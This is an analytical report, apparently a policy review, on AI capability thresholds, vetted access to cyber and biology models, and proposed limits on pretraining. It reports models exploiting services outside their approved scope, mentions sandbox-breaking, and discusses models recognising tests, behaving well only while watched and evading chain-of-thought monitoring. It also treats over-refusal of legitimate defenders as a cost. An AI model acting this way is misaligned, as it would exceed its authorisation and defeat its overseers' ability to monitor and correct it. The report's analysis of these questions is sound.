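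OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a right answer. By that score, Rosalind got 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. It passed the corresponding threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. The correction is cautious, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

CB-2 and Critical are harder to test because they concern expert work that nobody has done before. Anthropic had teams of specialists use Mythos 5.2 on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released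 in September. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated small variations on existing work or cited papers that were only superficially relevant.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, which implies that the weaker Opus 5.5 had not either. The commentator agrees, but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind. Unless it specifies one, risk could rise gradually until a model crosses CB-2 without anyone noticing.

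OpenAI's experts found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company rated High (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Two leading specialists in pandemic science questioned a version without the usual restrictions to see whether it would offer dangerous ideas to someone who did not know what to ask. They concluded that the model struggles to combine known concepts into new threats (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). One pilot exercise with two people is weak evidence for a rating, but both companies' experts found the models weakest at judgement and originality.

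Some related abilities are improving quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets in a partner's laboratory. Scientists normally need considerable expertise to run and combine the specialised programs for this work. A general-purpose model that relies less on those programs reduces the need for that expertise. Meta lists the use of such programs among the abilities that could enable the two biological outcomes it considers most serious.

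### Who may use a model above the threshold

Developers still sell models that have reached these levels, but they restrict their use for biology. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for approved users. Fable's classifiers block most biology research requests and send them to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who can access it.

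*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a finer division. It sorts 542 prompts, written by specialists to test refusals, into three groups: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which models should restrict; risky research topics, which verified researchers should be able to discuss; and ordinary biology, which should be open to everyone. By that standard, a public model that blocks most biology research is too strict, and a model should still refuse some requests from approved users. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

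Scientific credentials don't guarantee that a user is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Checking only their qualifications might have let them through. The case also weakens the shared threshold's assumption that novices are the main concern.

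### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Most of the evidence behind these ratings comes from questions and written exercises. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested models' advice in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet, on tasks that stand in for the skills of concern. Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

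The group with models did somewhat better on individual tasks. The researchers estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a model lowering a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. About 19 in 20 failed to finish even with help. The result suggests that OpenAI was cautious when it rated ChatGPT agent High in the same period. It does not show that the rating was wrong, because OpenAI had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger. Also, so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If a model had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial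 of this size would have detected this only about a quarter of the time.

The trial cannot establish whether a 1.4-fold gain is "meaningful" or "significant", because no company has attached a number to those words. OpenAI's threshold requires measuring uplift against the tools of 2021, but the trial's comparison group had the internet of 2025. The trial also provides no evidence about CB-2, because it tested novices and CB-2 concerns well-funded scientists.

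A later analysis gives a reason to expect a different result from newer models. SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Bad advice may therefore explain part of the novices' failure, which many people had attributed to laboratory skill that can't be learned from text. If so, more accurate models would remove that part. The case for a threshold today depends on repeating the trial with current models and more people.

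### Checks on DNA orders and laboratory work

A person with good instructions still needs materials, and some of these come from companies that can refuse a sale. Many laboratories, for example, order custom DNA. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA before shipping it. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from an open-weight model, a jailbroken chatbot or a textbook.

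In 2024 the US government told agencies that fund research to require their grant holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement did not cover customers who spent their own money. The government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules tempered praise, according to a Science article listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

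Screening works best against known threats because it starts from a list of them. A novel design may resemble nothing on the list, so screening gives the least protection against the weapons that CB-2 covers. It also applies only to suppliers that take part, and it does not cover materials that people can get without ordering DNA. These gaps are a reason to keep limits on models as well. But a supplier, unlike a developer, has a specific customer asking for a specific object.

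Some automated laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet for machines to carry out, so a person, or a model acting for one, could run an experiment without entering the building. The operator can verify the customer, examine the materials and have a scientist approve the procedure. OpenAI imposes a similar rule by contract, requiring GPT-Rosalind-6 customers to have a qualified person review the model's results before relying on them for an experiment, a publication or any other important decision.

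That review would matter more as models learn to run whole experiments. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, Sequitur Research built a simulated laboratory and asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, a task that represented several weeks of work. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without human guidance after the start. This task is close to the second condition for OpenAI's Critical level, but OpenAI, as quoted by Turner, says it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for the test. A simulation also leaves out much of what goes wrong with real equipment.

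### No capability threshold for robots

No developer is known to have a capability threshold for robotics outside biology and chemistry. Meta limits its framework to cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and mentions robot control only as an example of a new function that could require a new safety report. Anthropic's policy lists robotics among the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, but for now the company tests for this only in AI research. Applied to robotics, that threshold would concern a model's ability to invent better robots, so a model could be very good at controlling robots without coming near it.

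Meta's criteria may partly explain the gap. The company includes an outcome only if it can describe how the outcome would come about, the outcome would be catastrophic and could not happen without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or irreparable. A robot arm crushing a worker's hand is a serious harm that meets few of these conditions. A takeover of thousands of machines at once might meet them all, but companies would probably treat it as a cyberattack.

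Cyber thresholds cover some physical risks. For example, a model that could break into a power station's control system would count towards OpenAI's cybersecurity levels. But cyber thresholds do not cover a model that the station's owner has deliberately connected to the controls, which could cause an accident by making a bad decision, without any hacking skill.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The supplier must manage the risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review,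 2026). Road vehicles mostly fall under their own approval rules.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets a limit that engineers can check more directly. If a machine's behaviour can change as it learns, its control system must still keep it within a defined task and space. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour can change in this way. For a warehouse robot, the manufacturer might fix the area it can enter and the force it can apply, and those limits would hold however capable the model controlling it became. They help less when the danger depends on context, because a robot may stay within every limit on speed and force while putting a bottle of bleach beside the drinking glasses.

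*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduces a test for such mistakes called ASIMOV. The researchers generated risky situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, then compared models' judgements with people's. A model given the best set of written rules agreed with people 84.3% of the time. The test measures judgement in described scenes, and no published threshold sets the score a model needs before a company may connect it to a robot.

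### Weapons and human judgement

Military rules limit the use of autonomous weapons. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic testing.

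The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Officials decide what level of judgement is appropriate for a given weapon and setting. An interceptor that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can respond, so its operator exercises judgement by deciding when and where to switch it on. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a drone that searches a town for individual people. A capability threshold would not separate these cases well, because software that recognises missiles may be at least as advanced as software that recognises people.

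## Restricting who may use a cyber capability

The thresholds described so far are based on how dangerous a skill is. Supporters of vetted access think this is incomplete for cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need the same skill and differ only in whose systems they use it on. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from either. Refusing the request leaves the defender's software vulnerable and doesn't stop the attacker from looking for another tool.

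A developer can't decide whether to allow a cyber request from the request alone, so it also considers who is asking. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It adds that safeguards can't wait for a single future threshold, because people already get stronger results from existing models by giving them more computing time. In practice, companies use a capability threshold to decide when to restrict a model and vetting to decide for whom to relax the restriction.

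### From application to withdrawal

Ordinary customers get a model that refuses clearly malicious requests, and classifiers monitor their traffic. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it routed suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. These filters also flag legitimate work. By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

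A defender who wants fewer refusals from OpenAI's models must first prove their identity. Individuals submit a photo of a government identity document, which the company Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). Organisations name a contact person, pass an identity check and supply basic business information. Applicants may also have to describe their security work and how they would use the model. OpenAI considers the answers, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, then grants or refuses a tier of access.

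OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ between access tiers. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary customer, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. For an approved defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, writes a program to attack the address and tests it on the vulnerable server.

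The request in the last example contains no proof that the user owns the address, so at the top tier OpenAI relies heavily on its earlier checks and on the user's promise to attack only systems they have permission to test. Its participant terms make that promise contractually binding. Customers may give access only to their own staff, must report suspected misuse and are responsible for everything done with their credentials. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

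Providers continue to monitor approved users. OpenAI does not automatically let them use the models under "zero data retention", in which the provider keeps no record of what a customer sends. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos for 30 days by default, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be high-risk than from ordinary ones.

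### OpenAI's programme, from February to November 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company promised $10 million in credits to teams that repair open-source software and critical infrastructure. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

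In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the most trusted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code. It also gave the model to the US and British government institutes that test AI systems, so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

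The programme is now part of Daybreak, a larger set of security products. In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who review code, analyse malware and respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a client's systems and for research that requires working exploits.

OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model but not the model's own training to refuse, and that training was enough to block nearly all of these requests. The test didn't cover the routine work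 that Blue is meant for, where removing the filters may help much more.

Access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, has been narrower. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Daybreak customers received the model first. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers, then extend access through Blue. On 30 November, OpenAI's published rules still applied the standard safeguards to Blue users of Astra unless their organisation had Red approval.

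| Model | Without approval | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside a Red-approved organisation | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
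| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval brings fewer benefits with newer, more capable models. This affects individuals most. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few may still have Red as exceptions. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but has no ordinary way to get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

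GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected Red customers on 5 November, is also rated Critical. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That figure includes both the people who have Red and the probably much larger number who have Blue.

### Project Glasswing, and one model under two names

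Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepted the company's argument that the industry needed time to prepare.

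By 22 May about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in the Firefox release two versions before. These counts come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders cannot yet check most of them because publishing the details would help attackers.

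ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic first bound its partners to confidentiality, then allowed them to publish what they found. The change matters to outsiders who run the same software or make something similar. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations, which each had to meet its security requirements.

In its May update, Anthropic explained that it had not released Mythos-class models because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Less than three weeks later, it put one on general sale. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) covers the release of Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept this pairing through versions 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5.2 blocks requests for an exploit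 or a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses), and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. It handles biology research in much the same way, but with a different older model. Approved organisations can use Mythos, which lacks some of these blocks.

Anthropic sells a single model under two names so that it can offer the model to the public while reserving some of its abilities for people it has vetted. The safeguards on the public version can also block honest customers whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic has tried to reduce these blocks, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company says the safeguards are equally robust.

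A developer can also take a middle route and approve a product rather than a person. Since August, Anthropic's customers have been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, monitors it for changes and tracks repairs. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals the looser safeguards. These customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws, but the tool is built for defence, so Anthropic has less need to know exactly who they are.

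OpenAI offers a similar product, the Daybreak plugin for its programming tool Codex. The plugin scans code continuously, investigates what it finds and prepares patches for people to review. Users who want fewer refusals for defensive work outside the plugin apply for Blue or Red.

### Defenders who don't qualify

All the Glasswing partners named above are headquartered in the United States, and most are among the richest companies in the world. A hospital in a poor country may run software that none of them makes. The hospital may also have no security staff to describe in an application and no money for an enterprise contract. In May, Anthropic planned to expand the project with the US and "allied governments", which left defenders in other countries with no obvious way to join.

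Anthropic's best answer is that large companies repair software everyone uses. A hospital that runs Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes even if its staff have never heard of Mythos. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme that lets approved security companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, so the hospital might also buy protection from a company such as Cloudflare. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to secure open-source software.

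This protects the hospital only where it uses common products and keeps them up to date, so it does little for a records system that a local contractor wrote ten years ago. The contractor would need direct access to a capable model, and the most capable ones are the hardest to get. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say that even Blue's limits leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If so, vetting puts careful people at a disadvantage against those who ignore it. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones.

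### Private companies as gatekeepers

OpenAI says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It answers the charge that it does so by promising to use clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. Identity checks can work this way because a document is either genuine or not, but OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion. Its participant terms include no procedure for appeal, and no contract or purchase guarantees access.

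Companies also have commercial reasons to favour some applicants. A large customer is worth more than a lone researcher, and a researcher who embarrasses the company might worry about losing access. No published evidence shows that either company has abused its position in this way, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to prove such abuse.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies make these decisions. National AI safety institutes, or an international standards body, would sort AI systems into three tiers:

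| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3 | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not for public download |

The regulator would judge a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its declared purpose and proven safety, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A moderately capable model could therefore rise towards tier 3 if it runs for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. A declared purpose, such as education, could not lower the tier that a model's capability requires.

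Existing frameworks set out what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold. Toh and Jain propose using the same thresholds and tests to decide who may have the model, and having someone other than the seller check the evidence. This would answer the complaint about private gatekeepers, but public bodies can be slow, and a government might favour its own country's companies.

A harder problem is that the proposal assigns whole systems to tiers, while the company programmes distinguish between uses. Fable 5.2 is one of the most capable models on sale. Read literally, the tiers would restrict it to vetted organisations, so millions of ordinary programming tasks would need the same approval as writing exploits. A regulator could treat Fable and Mythos as separate systems because their safeguards differ. The public version's tier would then depend on whether its safeguards hold, which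 is separate from what the model can do.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

A thief who takes over an approved account gets its permissions without being vetted, so OpenAI has tightened logins. From June it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use protection against phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), and from September it required every individual in Daybreak to use a hardware security key. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts programming requests only from network addresses on an approved list. The setting that makes models refuse less is off by default, and an organisation has to turn it on for particular staff or projects.

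These measures make theft harder but do little about a dishonest approved user. A penetration tester might have a clean record and a real employer but still sell exploits on the side. Monitoring may catch this, but the tester's illegal work looks much like their legal work. OpenAI says on its application form that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Even a small rate of failure adds up across a large programme. Suppose 3,000 people have access and each account has a one in a thousand chance per year of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does is

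1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95%

With 50 accounts it would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the fairness and security objections conflict, because every small defender a company admits is another account to protect. Tiers are a reasonable compromise, since a stolen Blue account gives a thief much less than a stolen Red one.

The model can also exceed its permissions by itself, which checking a customer's identity does not prevent. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of tests without special instructions, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Over 10,000 similar tasks, that would mean about 7 violations instead of 551.

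### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Giving defenders a model first helps only if they repair their software before attackers get a similar one. Anthropic's May figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects show how much work it takes to get from having the model to having repaired software.

| Stage, for flaws of high or critical severity | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model estimated to be this serious | 6,202 |
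| Of those, examined by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be both real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unexamined reports | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several told Anthropic that they lacked the time. Some asked the company to slow down.

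The figure is early, and Anthropic gives good reasons to expect it to rise. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw is made public, and maintainers release some patches without announcing them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But a patch also has to reach the people who run the software, and until it does, attackers can study it to find the flaw.

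Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Security, then running the less capable Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They controlled the code and could pay people to change it. This suggests that, at least in open-source software, the shortage of maintainers limits the benefit of a head start more than the model's skill does.

OpenAI has begun to send patches with its vulnerability reports. It used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It disclosed 304 critical findings with candidate patches, and ETV Bharat reports that work on other fixes was still in progress. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says instead that owners had patched everything. It also cites TechCrunch's figure of $1.2 million for the cost of the Linux work.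 That is cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, but a maintainer still has to read each patch and check that it doesn't break something else.

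## A shared ceiling on how capable models may become

A developer can vet who uses a skill only if it knows that its model has the skill. OpenAI restricts exploit writing because its testers have seen models write exploits. Jakub Pachocki expects models to gain other abilities that nobody may be testing for, so he wants developers to limit the general capability that produces them. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November 2026, that a single number can track this capability across companies. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his central proposal for "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

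Pachocki thinks the abilities that are hard to foresee come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Most limits on particular uses are applied after pretraining and leave the abilities in the model's parameters. OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but answers questions that Astra refuses. A ceiling on pretraining would stop developers from creating more hidden abilities until they had better ways to monitor such abilities.

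Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. This limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

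A year earlier, OpenAI had taken a milder position. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports that the company said nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. It also called for research to inform decisions such as whether to slow development. The 2026 proposals would apply while a developer is still building the model.

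### From predictions to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Dwarkesh's *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* uses the example "The sky is". An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%, and training adjusts the parameters to raise it. The loss on each token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "blue" comes next, the loss is 11.5 at a probability of 0.001%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0 at 100%.

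Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average loss over a text that the model did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

The average probability a model gives the right token is e^(−log-perplexity). This is a geometric mean, so low probabilities pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. A model that gives one right token 90% and another 10% averages 30%, not 50%. Perplexity is e^(log-perplexity). GPT-4's perplexity of about 2.5 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

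| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Next window | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further major abilities, of unknown kinds |

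The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for this loss. With base 2 they would be about 50%, 53%, 59% and 62%.

A rise from 40% to 47%, the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics, can reflect a large improvement because OpenAI measures the score on computer code, much of which is easy to predict. Suppose that four tokens in five are practically certain, so that all the loss falls on the fifth, which requires understanding. A drop in the average loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then double the probability of getting that hard token right, from about 1.1% to 2.2%.

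Developers can calculate the score during training and stop at an agreed value, whereas many tests of dangerous skills need a finished model. The score also reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. He or she still thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

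### The case from mathematics

Pachocki's main example of a sudden change is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a score of about 0.76, one answer after another appeared in a single Slack thread to questions its staff mathematicians had long thought about. He thinks deep learning research could change as abruptly, because researchers in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. According to the Free Press Journal, he expects that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

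Better models would find better training methods, which would lower the score further and produce still better models. OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki also expects AI to help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

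The mathematics episode is suggestive, but it is one company's account of one upgrade. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that it happened but questions whether the lower score caused the new ability, because nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, says that nobody predicted where on the scale each ability would appear.

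That uncertainty supports a general limit, because developers cannot write a threshold for a skill they have not thought of. It also makes any particular limit hard to justify. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and the next dangerous ability could appear at 0.74 or not until 0.60.

### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's list of problems with using perplexity as a shared measure. One problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Most notably, a model becomes far more capable when it learns to reason step by step before answering, but its perplexity stays the same.

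OpenAI's history shows how large this gap can be. According to thezvi, the published graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning. Yet OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises nearly tripled in late 2025, during that same period. A ceiling based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of this gain in hacking skill.

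The graph also partly supports Pachocki's view. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It seems that either a better base model or better later training can produce dangerous skills. Pachocki would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements", but those measurements would have to include tests of particular skills, and such tests have all the difficulties that his proposal was meant to avoid.

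He also concedes that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about. A regulator cannot tell from a score of 0.76 whether a model can break into a power station. This is a particular problem for biological risk because the test text comes from OpenAI's internal code. A developer could make its model more useful to a weapon-maker by training it on more biology papers, while barely changing its score on code.

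Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect reader couldn't predict some text, because a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason. If that unavoidable loss is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about 27% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes about 64%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the minimum, even as each small improvement in the score brings a larger increase in ability. Developers who agreed to lower the limit in equal steps would therefore permit increasingly large jumps in ability, without knowing their size.

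His remaining caveat is that developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### Comparing one company with another

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change the score. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, though they predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenization method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

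Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way, and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use the data. Suleyman called this a special case. For other companies, he suggested dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so that the number of tokens doesn't affect the result.

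That would leave the problem of choosing a text. OpenAI's code is private, which helps keep it out of other companies' training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the published figures, as Diario TI notes. If every developer received a copy, one of them could train on it and get an excellent score without building a better model. Under a ceiling, however, a company near the limit would benefit from making its model look worse than it was. An independent tester with its own secret collection of text could run the comparison, but only if companies gave it access to their base models.

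### Why monitoring comes first

Altman and Brockman want the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on "monitorability", meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Their reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

Developers currently rely a good deal on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. A person or a second program can read it and may find, for example, a plan to cheat on a test. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's concern that this monitoring will work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of the milestone that would let developers pass the limit.

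He also expects existing methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, so a good result would be little evidence of how it behaves in actual use. This would also weaken other safety evidence. For example, OpenAI's cyber framework requires the company to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm inside OpenAI's systems, which is difficult if nobody can tell whether the model is misaligned.

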